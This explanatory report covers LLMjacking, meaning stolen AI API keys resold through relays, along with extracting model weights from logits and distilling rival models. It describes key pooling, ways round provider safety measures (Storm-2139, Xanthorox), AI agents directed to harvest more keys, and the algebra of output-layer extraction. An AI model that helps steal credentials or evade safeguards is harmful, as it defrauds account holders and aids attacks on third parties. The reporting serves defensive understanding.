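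Sysdig calls LLMjacking "the new cryptomining", and Infor.pl quotes Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat research group, making much the same comparison. But Google and Mandiant say that cryptojacking uses up resources gradually, whereas LLMjacking can produce a large spike in charges within hours. One likely reason is that a miner has to rent and start machines, while an AI provider already has thousands running the model, ready for its largest customers. This is a difference of degree, since a thief with permission to rent thousands of machines could also run up a large bill in a day.

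The two crimes differ more in how much of the victim's loss the thief gains. A miner gains only the value of the coins, which on rented cloud machines is normally less than the rent. If it were more, people would rent the machines honestly and mine until the profit disappeared. Much of a cryptojacking victim's money therefore buys computation that produces little of value to anyone.

A stolen model key gives the thief access that honest customers buy at list price. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that one marketplace resold access at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price, so each dollar on the victim's bill could bring the thief 40 to 60 cents. That is probably close to the most a thief can earn. The thief in the November case supplied a service that sold unlimited use for about $60 a month, and the service would need more than 16,000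 subscribers to take in $1 million in a month. Thieves who use the models themselves gain only what the answers are worth to them, which may be much less than the list price. Some attackers may gain nothing. CrowdStrike uses the term "cost harvesting" for attacks that deliberately run up a victim's AI bill to cause financial harm.

Fraud with text-message services works in a similar way. Companies pay a messaging service for each text they send, such as a login code. A thief with the company's key can send thousands of texts to numbers run by a dishonest phone operator, which shares its delivery fees with the thief. Some fraudsters can do this without a key, by entering the numbers into the company's sign-up form. The company is billed the full price of every text, while the thief gets a share of the delivery fee and the messaging service and other phone networks keep the rest. A thief can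 also use the key to send advertisements for paying clients. As with a stolen model key, the thief is then selling the same service that the victim pays for.

The size and speed of the bill largely support the view that stolen AI keys are the same kind of risk as other stolen keys. Model access is unusually attractive to thieves because it is expensive, available at once and easy to resell, and Google expects criminals to favour it over cryptojacking for that reason. But an ordinary cloud or messaging key can also give a thief costly services to use or sell at the victim's expense, and METR's $600,000 loss would have been the same kind of loss if the thief had run up the bill by mining cryptocurrency.

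## Who uses stolen model access, and who is held responsible?

The thief who made more than 500,000 calls in eight hours was probably sending prompts that other people had written. The stolen keys supplied access for Jet Night, a service that sells access to AI models. Its subscribers wrote the prompts and paid Jet Night, while the company that owned the keys received a bill of nearly $1 million.

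Jet Night is a relay, a service that passes customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, with or without permission. Some relays pay for the access they resell. Others get it from thieves, from free offers meant for new customers, or from sources they don't disclose.

### How a stolen key reaches a customer

Google and Mandiant found one group breaking into companies and another selling the stolen access, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026). The seller keeps the stolen keys in a pool and gives each customer a separate key. The service looks like a normal model service to the customer and works with ordinary coding tools. The seller's relay attaches one of the pooled keys to each request, forwards it to the provider and returns the answer. The provider receives what looks like a valid request from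 the victim's account.

In some of Unit 42's cases, relays were using stolen credentials within minutes of the theft. Unit 42 says relays can generate tens of millions of calls a day.

Pooling also makes the loss of any one key less important to the seller. Jet Night has announced several outages on its Telegram channel, and Google thinks they happened because victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys. Revoking a key stops the charges for that victim, but the relay moves its customers to another victim's key. Some sellers also promise customers a free replacement if a provider blocks the account they bought, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report.

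Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which the security company Pillar Security uncovered, had a similar supply chain but did not depend on stolen keys. One part searched the internet for models and gateways that their owners had left open to anyone, and another checked which ones worked. A marketplace called silver.inc then sold access to models from more than 30 providers, taking payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal. Pillar's decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, Techzine reports. When an exposed system was connected to a paid model, the system's owner paid the full price of silver.inc customers' use.

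### Cheap access and where it comes from

Discounts vary widely. LB.ua reports that Google's researchers found sellers on underground markets offering up to 97 percent off. Okta, which makes login software, puts the usual discount on subscriptions at 70 to 90 percent in its study *free tokens for sale*. The table compares four sellers. The last, CloseRouter, appears in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*. Its price is for input to GLM, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

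| Seller | Price compared with the official one | Source of the access |
|---|---|---|
| Jet Night | About $60 a month, against $100–250 for a comparable subscription | Stolen keys, at least in part |
| silver.inc | 40–60% off | Systems that their owners left exposed |
| Poison Claude | 5–15% of list price | Free cloud credits, according to the seller |
| CloseRouter | $0.053 per million tokens, against $1.12 | Unknown |

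Google believes Jet Night charges too little to make a profit without stolen keys. Price alone is weak evidence of theft, though, since Poison Claude charges even less and says it uses free credits. Stronger evidence against Jet Night comes from a case in which Google connected a particular victim's stolen keys to the service. CloseRouter's low price may have an innocent explanation, because anyone with suitable machines can run GLM without buying access from its developer.

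Poison Claude says on its website that it pools AWS accounts that have new-customer credits and spreads its customers' requests across them. Amazon gave new AWS customers $100 in credits that they could spend on Bedrock, and up to $100 more for trying certain features. Poison Claude charges 5 to 15 percent of list price, so $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15, and it can profit only if an account costs less than that to obtain. Okta thinks the accounts probably come from fraudulent sign-ups. A status page that the operators had left exposed showed 881 users, 872 of them active.

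Another service, Ecomagent, says its discounts come from the credits that AI and cloud companies give to startups. If what they say is true, neither business needs to steal anyone's key. No account holder would get an unexpected large bill, and the company that gave away the credits would bear the loss.

Others repackage free access. Hou and colleagues studied 513 open-source projects that let programs use models through free chat websites and coding tools, as if these were paid developer services. More than half can use the free websites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. Most of them imitate the messages that the website itself would send. A similar project that the researchers cite turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a model for writing software.

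Developers created 93 percent of the projects in 2026, and almost half between August and October. This activity usually breaks the services' terms. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could obtain, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, account sharing or passing the service on to others.

Hou and colleagues excluded projects that rely only on paid subscriptions or developer keys, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much of the resale market relies on stolen access. Not every project is a business, either. Half had at most one "star", GitHub's mark of approval, and many may serve only the people who wrote them. But some operators use such software to supply other people with model access. In April 2026 the maintainer of one DeepSeek project raised concerns that people were registering accounts in bulk and using the software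 to relay strangers' requests.

Stolen keys compete with free accounts. One seller told Okta that an account created for the purpose, at $40, was better than a hacked one because the provider was less likely to close it. The seller turned out to be a swindler whose account came with only a free trial, so the claim is weak evidence about which accounts providers close, though it does suggest that buyers worry about closures.

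### Why people buy from relays

Many customers are developers who want cheap access, according to Unit 42. Others can't buy from the provider at all. Some American companies don't offer their best models in China, and China blocks some American models. Okta found that Chinese-language sellers seemed to outnumber English-language criminal sellers and to operate on a much larger scale. As early as 2024, Sysdig found thieves selling access to people whom providers had banned and to organisations in countries under sanctions.

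Providers have responded by checking their customers' identities more carefully. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new users for a government identity document and a live photograph. Such checks make fake accounts harder to open, but they make an existing account more valuable to someone who can't pass them. Jamie Collier, the Google adviser, told journalists that criminals pay little for an individual's AI account but will pay for a company's. Infor.pl, citing Google's research, reports that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026.

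Relays also offer some anonymity. They usually accept cryptocurrency, and many ask for no personal details. The provider sees only the relay's network address unless the relay passes on the customer's.

A relay's operator can read everything customers send, because the relay has to decrypt each request before forwarding it. A programmer who asks for help with an employer's code therefore exposes that code to the operator. The operator can also search the prompts for passwords or sell the prompts. Okta cites the newsletter ChinaTalk's finding that prompts are an important extra source of income for Chinese relays. Other companies may want the answers for distillation, which means training their own models on them.

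Customers may also get a different model from the one they pay for. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They asked each relay factual questions that the real model answers correctly and several cheaper models get wrong, then compared the answers with those from the official service. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the provider gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more.

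A gap that large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time if price made no difference, so it is evidence, but not proof, that cheap relays are less faithful. The test also can't prove that a relay swapped models, since altered instructions or settings could also change the answers. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the verdict changed for seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model they retested. They also left out relays that accept only cryptocurrency, so the results may not apply to sellers like those on criminal forums.

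Wu and colleagues also found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The researchers could check account balances at six relays, and one of these had charged for the extra tokens. A customer who pays less per token can therefore lose some of the saving by being billed for more tokens.

Some people looking for shared access are also victims of theft. One group in Google's report used a fake sign-up page for a community of model users to trick visitors into pasting in data that contained a working access token. The group could then use the token without the visitors' passwords.

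### Whose account it was

Providers enforce their rules largely through accounts. They can refuse an account from a certain country, ask its owner for identification or ban it for abuse. A thief with a stolen key avoids these checks because the account holder has already passed them. The provider then records the thief's prohibited requests as coming from the account holder, perhaps a dental insurer or a software company that knew nothing about them.

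Relays make the records harder to interpret. One victim's account may carry requests from hundreds of strangers, most of them asking for help with ordinary code. The requests of one abusive relay customer may also be spread across many victims' accounts, so a provider that examines one account at a time will see only part of that customer's behaviour. Suspending a victim's account stops the victim's own programs as well as the thief's.

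The victim's contract may barely address theft. Microsoft's customer agreement requires customers to control how "End Users" use its products and makes them responsible for any use that breaks the agreement. The clause fits employees and invited guests well, but it is less clear whether it covers a thief.

Microsoft has treated customers whose keys were stolen as victims. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people over a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen API keys to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, got around the safety measures and produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. The celebrities had no connection with the stolen accounts, and revoking the keys could not remove images that people had already saved.

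Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that members of the network had collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources. Microsoft divides the network into people who wrote the tools, people who supplied access to the models, and people who made the images. Its lawsuit is mainly about the conduct of these three groups, and seeks damages under laws on computer break-ins, copyright protection, trademarks and organised crime. In the suit, Microsoft presents its customers as people it wants to protect.

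A federal judge in Virginia allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The seizure and the release of the court papers set members of the network against each other, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement.

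No judgment on the claims appears to have been published since then. Microsoft's list of past operations, *disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, describes Storm-2139 in the past tense, but that does not show how the case ended. The suit shows that a provider can pursue the people behind the misuse instead of the account holder, but doing so took a large company's investigators and lawyers, with defendants in several countries. A small business whose key appears in an abuse report doesn't have those resources to show who made the requests.

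### Stolen keys as fuel for attacks

Some thieves use stolen model access to attack other computers. On a restricted criminal forum, a seller offers MONST3R-AI, a tool that uses hosted models to look for weaknesses in other people's systems. The buyer supplies a list of targets and stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, and the keys' owners pay for the work. The buyer can also cap how much the tool spends.

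The security company Bitsight found MONST3R-AI while monitoring 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. The seller claims that the tool made 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but the figures come from the seller's own control panel and Bitsight could not verify them. A stolen key reaches the same model as a paid one, and the model may still refuse requests, so the key cannot by itself sidestep the provider's safety training, although Help Net Security writes that the arrangement does. A stolen key does let the attacker avoid the bill and a ban in their own name.

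Amazon has described a campaign in which attackers used stolen keys to run AI agents that stole more keys. It lasted from 3 October 2026 until Amazon disrupted it on 5 November, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The attackers used Artex, an open-source program that directs AI agents in testing computer systems for weaknesses. The agents looked for exposed AI applications and gateways, took the keys they found, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. They then used keys from the pool to access the models they needed to keep searching.

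The attackers chose the targets and set the priorities. They told the agents to work through a fixed sequence of countries, favour companies' live systems over personal projects, and avoid targets in mainland China. Amazon linked the activity, with moderate confidence, to several China-connected groups, partly because the prompts were in simplified Chinese and the systems were set to China's time zone.

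Amazon learned all this because the agents sent requests to its decoys, which imitated popular services for accessing language models. The requests contained the agents' working notes. The attackers had exposed their prompts to Amazon, just as a relay's customers expose theirs to its operator.

The notes named hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the agents did not necessarily break into all of them. An agent's account of its own progress may be wrong, so the evidence that the operation funded itself is stronger than the evidence for its size. Each working key could help pay for the search for the next one, so a victim who was slow to revoke a key may have funded thefts from others.

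### Hijacked servers and models anyone can run

For decades, attackers have hidden by breaking into a company's server and launching attacks from it, so that the target's records point to the company. A stolen model key instead hides who asked the model for help. The attack still comes from whatever machine runs the attacker's software, and only the model provider's records point to the key's owner. The owner may therefore never hear from the target, and the target may never learn that a hosted model was involved.

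Attackers already used other kinds of stolen access to act under a victim's name, so the stronger argument that stolen model access is a new kind of risk is that the model also supplies some of the skill. An attacker on a hijacked server has to bring programs and know how to use them, whereas a capable model can write a program, read the error when it fails and try something else. Crystal Morin of Sysdig said in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that in about two years thieves had gone from using other people's models for college homework to using them to build attack tools.

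Paying customers get the same capabilities, so stealing access adds less to an attacker's abilities than the model itself does. Avoiding the bill matters more to an attacker who runs an agent than to one who types questions, because an agent may send thousands of long requests to finish one job. According to LB.ua's summary of the Financial Times report, criminals use expensive models cheaply, while their victims have to pay for the same models to defend themselves.

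Open-weight models weaken the argument further. Someone who downloads one can run it on rented machines, where no provider checks the requests or closes the account. Some forum members alter these models so that they stop refusing harmful requests. Bitsight found that forum posts about open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek had risen sharply, and that skilled criminals were moving towards them. The most popular topic was still getting hosted models to ignore their safety rules. Forum posts are only a rough guide to what people do.

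An attacker gains from a stolen key only if the hosted model does the job better than a free one or if it is worth having someone else pay for the computation. The first condition may not hold for much of today's misuse. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) describes the most notable abuse of its models that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and fraud. Apart from one case of distillation, none of it involved Anthropic's most capable model classes, Fable and Mythos. Attackers who can do serious harm with a less capable model have less need to steal access to the best one.

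Criminals still want hosted models, and for now some prefer them to models they could download. The rising price of stolen accounts suggests this, as does Xanthorox, a criminal service presented as an independent model. Google found that it relied on commercial models whose safety rules its operators had bypassed.

Attackers who choose open-weight models still need computers to run them, and some steal access to those too. Sysdig found someone testing an attack tool that ran on another person's open-weight model, which the owner had left on the internet without a password. Other groups, including a group of Chinese spies, have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own models. In these cases, there is no API key to revoke and no model provider to notice the requests. The owner has lost control of a server, a kind of theft that companies faced long before language models.

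## What do a model's answers reveal about its internal parameters?

A hosted model uses its weights to calculate each answer, and someone who knows the form of the calculation can sometimes work backwards from the answers to the weights. Researchers call this model extraction. The term also covers distillation, which doesn't require recovering any of the weights.

### Solving for a small model

In 2016, companies such as Amazon and Google sold simpler AI services that trained a small predictive model on a customer's data and charged users for each prediction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a user could often work out the whole model from a modest number of predictions.

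The easiest case is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a spam filter uses two inputs: x₁ is 1 if an email contains a link and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ is 1 if the recipient knows the sender and 0 otherwise. The filter adds up a score t and converts it into a probability p:

t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant β are secret. A user who sees the exact probability p can reverse the second step by calculating t = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Each answer then gives one equation in the three unknowns, so three suitable emails are enough to find them.

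| Email | Probability of spam (rounded) | t | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link, unknown sender | 26.9% | −1 | β = −1 |
| Link, unknown sender | 88.1% | 2 | w₁ + β = 2 |
| No link, known sender | 4.7% | −3 | w₂ + β = −3 |

So β is −1, w₁ is 3 and w₂ is −2. The user can now predict the filter's answer for an email from a known sender that contains a link, without querying it. The score is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, which gives a probability of 50 percent.

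A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so it takes d + 1 queries to solve for them. Each query has to add new information, since asking about the same email again would give the same equation. The logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues tested took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tried. On Google's service, the queries would have cost less than 10 cents. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the model was trained on, so a copy can cost far less than the original.

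The researchers targeted models they had trained themselves. They fully extracted models from two commercial services, Amazon's and BigML's. Extracting two models from Amazon's service took 650 and 1,485 queries, and less than three minutes each.

The approach also worked on small neural networks, although the equations are harder to solve. For a network with 2,225 unknown numbers, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9 percent of the time. Returning only the verdict, such as "spam", without the probabilities slowed extraction, by up to 100 times for some models, but didn't prevent it.

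Any service that calculates its answers with a simple secret formula has this weakness, whether or not it uses AI and whether or not the person asking has stolen a key. For example, a courier that charges a fixed fee plus a rate per kilogram reveals both numbers to anyone who asks for quotes on two different weights.

### Why the last layer is easier than the rest

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why earlier methods can't recover all of a large language model's parameters. Many of those methods change the input numbers by tiny amounts and measure how the output changes, but a language model accepts only tokens from a fixed list. It also contains types of layers that the methods can't handle, and its API returns numbers with limited precision.

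Size is another obstacle. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) mentions the extraction of a network with 1.2 million parameters, or weights. LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has about 54,000 times as many.

The last step of a language model's calculation is much simpler than the others. By then, the model has boiled the whole prompt down to a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The output layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by h gives the logits, z, which are the scores the model assigns to every possible next token:

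z = Wh

LLaMA 65B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a hidden width of only 8,192. Each list of logits therefore contains 32,000 numbers, all calculated from the same 8,192. This leaves a pattern in the logits that someone can detect without ever seeing W or h.

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of two has the same pattern:

| Token | Row of W | Logits for prompt 1, h = (2, 1) | Logits for prompt 2, h = (1, 3) | Logits for prompt 3, h = (3, −1) |
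|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| ran | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

A token's logit is the first number in its row times the first number in h, plus the second number in its row times the second number in h. For "sat" and the first prompt, this gives 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3.

A customer who can see the logits but not W or h can still work out the hidden width. The third list of logits is exactly twice the first minus the second, and the logits for any further prompt would also be a multiple of the first list plus a multiple of the second. The logits of four tokens could vary in four independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the hidden width is two.

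With thousands of prompts, such mixtures are too hard to spot by eye, so researchers use a standard technique called singular value decomposition. It breaks a table of numbers into independent patterns and gives each one a size, called its singular value. For the three lists above, the singular values are about 6.7, 5.5 and 0. Two are above zero, so the width is again two. In a real model, rounding errors make the values that should be zero slightly larger, so researchers look for a sharp drop in the values. The number of prompts must also exceed the width, or every new list will look independent of the others.

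The customer can also learn something about W. The first two lists of logits, side by side, make a table with the rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (1, −2). These rows are related to each other in the same way as the rows of W, though they aren't the same rows. For example, in both tables the row for "sat" is the sum of the rows for "cat" and "dog".

The two tables differ by a transformation that depends on h, which the customer can't see. More questions won't reveal it, because a model could use the customer's table as its output layer, adjust its hidden states to compensate, and give exactly the same answers. In mathematical terms, the method recovers W "up to" an unknown linear transformation.

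### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned complete lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for up to five of the most likely tokens. A log probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in the list, so two tokens' log probabilities differ by the same amount as their logits. Customers could also use a setting called logit bias to make chosen tokens more or less likely. By combining the two features, they could reconstruct the full list.

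The researchers first tested the algebra on six open models whose widths they could check. For five of them, the result was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary precision that model uses only 757 independent directions.

The researchers then tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked them not to publish two.

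| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

According to the paper's results table, the researchers recovered the whole layer for two models, ada and babbage. For the other three, they only estimated the cost, to protect the weights. One passage in the paper nevertheless describes recovery of the whole layer as working on all five models. The two recovered layers were nearly identical to the real ones once the researchers allowed for the unknown transformation. The researchers deleted the data afterwards.

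The output layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it contains 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 percent of the total. In LLaMA 7B the share is about 1.9 percent. Recovery of the layer would still be incomplete, because the unknown transformation for LLaMA 65B contains another 67 million numbers. Carlini and colleagues show that an attacker could in principle work out about half of these from the model's answers, but the researchers had no efficient way to do it.

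Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered much the same method and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of token probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

The researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data would make a model look wider than it is. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so the researchers thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. OpenAI didn't confirm the guess, so it is weaker evidence than the widths Carlini and colleagues found.

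A rival could use such an estimate to judge how much a competitor spends on each answer. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that knowing the width doesn't improve the rival's own model. They thought the method did more good than harm, because customers could use it to audit providers. Each model's logits follow a distinctive pattern, so a customer who recorded it could later detect unannounced changes to the model. They saw no reason in these findings for providers to restrict their APIs.

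### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies in December 2023. According to their companion post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited the use of log probabilities and logit bias together. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models had not been vulnerable.

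In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a customer reported that the change had broken a program. Logit bias still affected which tokens the model produced, but it no longer altered the returned log probabilities. The customer had been using the two features together to track particular tokens, so the restriction also caused problems for people with no interest in the weights.

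Extraction was still possible after the restriction, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that it cost about ten times as much with only one of the features as with both. Someone with only logit bias could still infer the logits from the tokens the model output. Removing logit bias would have been safer, but some customers use it to keep a model from producing certain words.

Another defence is to add noise to the logits. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) tests noise designed to conceal the model's hidden width and measures how much it harms the model's quality. Carlini and colleagues also suggest making a model look wider than it is by adding a few meaningless directions to its last layer.

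OpenAI has since withdrawn log probabilities from some of its models entirely. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* (2026), a customer posted an error message saying that reasoning models don't support them, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. OpenAI's developer guidance for GPT-6 says that customers can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If reasoning models still don't support log probabilities, neither model returns them, and the 2024 method won't work on either.

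### What answers can still reveal

Later research has found ways to learn about a model from less information. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an API that returns only the log probability of the token the model produced and doesn't let users set a logit bias. Its method, NightVision, repeatedly sends the model the same prompts. Eventually many of the same tokens appear for many of the prompts, and their log probabilities fill in a table like the one in the toy example.

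NightVision also uses timing. With long inputs, the time before the first token appears grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, the width and the square of the input's length. A customer who has estimated the width can therefore use this delay, which providers can't easily hide, to estimate the number of layers and then the total number of parameters.

On 32 open models, estimates of width were off by 23 percent on average. They were exact for four models and within 10 percent for 12. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and total size were off by about half. The researchers didn't test commercial services, where varying traffic and hardware could make timing less reliable.

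The method is also expensive. For the models whose width it estimated to within 30 percent, it needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method, typically about 400 billion. Most of these are input tokens, so at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million they would cost at least $3.2 million. A large AI company could afford that, but it would get only a rough estimate of the dimensions of a rival's model.

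A single request can reveal how precisely a model stores its logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred this from the log probabilities the model returned. Computers round numbers to steps that are finer or coarser depending on the format. Log probabilities are logits minus a constant, which hides those steps, but only certain constants, when added back, would put all 20 values on the same scale. The paper found that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o a coarser 16-bit format. This reveals a detail of how OpenAI runs its models, but almost nothing about their weights.

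Some methods need only the text of a model's answers, so withholding log probabilities can't stop them. Ellis and colleagues describe a 2026 method by a researcher named Li that estimates a model's size from its answers to obscure factual questions. A model needs parameters to store facts, so its score roughly indicates its size once the researcher has calibrated the test on open models. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, describes a tool that can identify which of 42 model versions an application uses, with more than 95 percent accuracy after eight exchanges.

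*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes a way to learn more about the output layer's weights. Many models rescale the hidden state before the last step, which forces the logits onto a many-dimensional ellipse. The method fits that ellipse to the logits, but it needs the log probability of every token in the vocabulary, which is much more than current APIs return.

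### Where the algebra stops

None of these methods produces a working copy of a model; they recover only its dimensions or one of its layers. The output layer can't answer a question by itself because it needs the hidden state that the earlier layers calculate. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method even to the second-to-last layer. The method relies on the last step being purely linear, which the earlier steps aren't.

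Researchers have recovered parts of the inner layers in much easier conditions. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) studied small image-recognition models that use the same kind of inner block as language models. With 8,193 queries to one block, the researchers recovered the directions of its first set of weights with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. They then used further queries to fit the block's remaining weights. When they replaced the original block with their reconstruction, the model gave the same top answer as before more than 92 percent of the time.

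But every query put chosen numbers directly into the block and read its raw output, whereas an ordinary customer sends text through the whole model and sees only the end result. Hasan and Vassilev suggest direct access could arise when a company splits a model between several computers. The number of queries needed grows with the square of the block's input width. For a block as wide as LLaMA 65B's, their formula gives about 134 million queries.

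Theoretical work has not settled how far extraction could go. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the weights of attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, but describes its setting as simplified and without immediate implications. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, build on the observation that tables of log probabilities from real models have fewer independent patterns than their size would allow. They prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property from its logits. "Efficient" means that the work grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets bigger, but it could still be too expensive for a commercial model. The result is also about reproducing the model's behavior, and doesn't guarantee recovery of its original weights.

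Recovering one layer can matter a great deal when that layer is the only secret. A company may take a public model, add a final layer and train only that layer, for example to sort insurance claims. *From Models to Services* notes that researchers have recovered such layers when they knew the public part. In the toy example, anyone with the public part can calculate h for every prompt. This leaves no unknown transformation, so they can find W by solving ordinary equations, as with the spam filter. The company that trained the layer bears the loss, and it may be the account holder rather than the provider.

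### What a stolen key adds

A thief with an ordinary API key can send the same queries as a paying customer and get the same numbers back. Carlini and colleagues' highest estimate of the cost of extracting an output layer was $8,000, less than many victims of LLMjacking have been billed in a night. A rival company that wanted the output layer of gpt-3.5-turbo in early 2024 therefore had little reason to steal a key.

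NightVision is expensive enough for the cost to matter, but it would still be a poor use of stolen access. One marketplace resold access at 40 to 60 cents on the dollar, so a thief could sell $3.2 million worth of usage for $1.3 million to $1.9 million. Spending that usage on NightVision would make sense only if a rough estimate of a model's width were worth more than the thief could get by selling it.

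Stolen keys could also help someone get around the limits on a single account. NightVision's 400 billion tokens amount to about 10 billion short requests. At 4,000 requests a minute, Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5, one account would need almost five years to send them. Someone with 60 stolen keys could finish in a month. Carlini and colleagues suggest that providers look for suspicious query patterns, but say such defences often fail. Spreading the queries over many victims' accounts, as relays do, would make the patterns harder to see. A rival could get some of the same advantages by opening many accounts under false names.

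A stolen key gives a thief much more when the public can't buy access to the model. The insurance company's claims sorter may answer only requests that carry the company's own key, so a thief who stole it could recover a layer that outsiders couldn't otherwise probe. Revoking the key wouldn't get the stolen weights back. The company would have to retrain the layer to make them out of date, and even then the old version might still sort claims well.

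## Can a rival copy a model's abilities by querying it?

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without recovering any of its weights. This is called distillation, and engineers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and Google Cloud offers customers tools for doing this. Disputes arise when one company distils another's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

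### From answers to a student

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing faulty programs. It sends several thousand of them to the teacher model and saves the replies. Some replies will be wrong, so the company keeps only those that pass a test. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the same filter for reasoning problems with known answers.

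The company then trains the student on what remains. The student reads a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more likely. The number that training tries to reduce is the loss. When the company has only the text of the answers, the loss for one answer is:

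loss = −[ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂) + … + ln p(yₙ)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p(y₁) is the probability the student gave to the first token. A student that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

A company that could see the teacher's probabilities for every possible token could use a more informative loss. At each position in the answer, it would be:

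loss = −[q(a) ln p(a) + q(b) ln p(b) + …]

The sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary (a, b and so on), q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. Take a sentence that begins "The weather is", with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 60% | 20% |
| wet | 30% | 30% |
| hot | 10% | 50% |

If the teacher writes "cold", the text-only loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and the student learns only to favour "cold". The loss from full probabilities is 1.40, and it falls to its minimum of 0.90 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. With full probabilities, the student also learns from a single answer that "wet" is reasonable and "hot" is unlikely.

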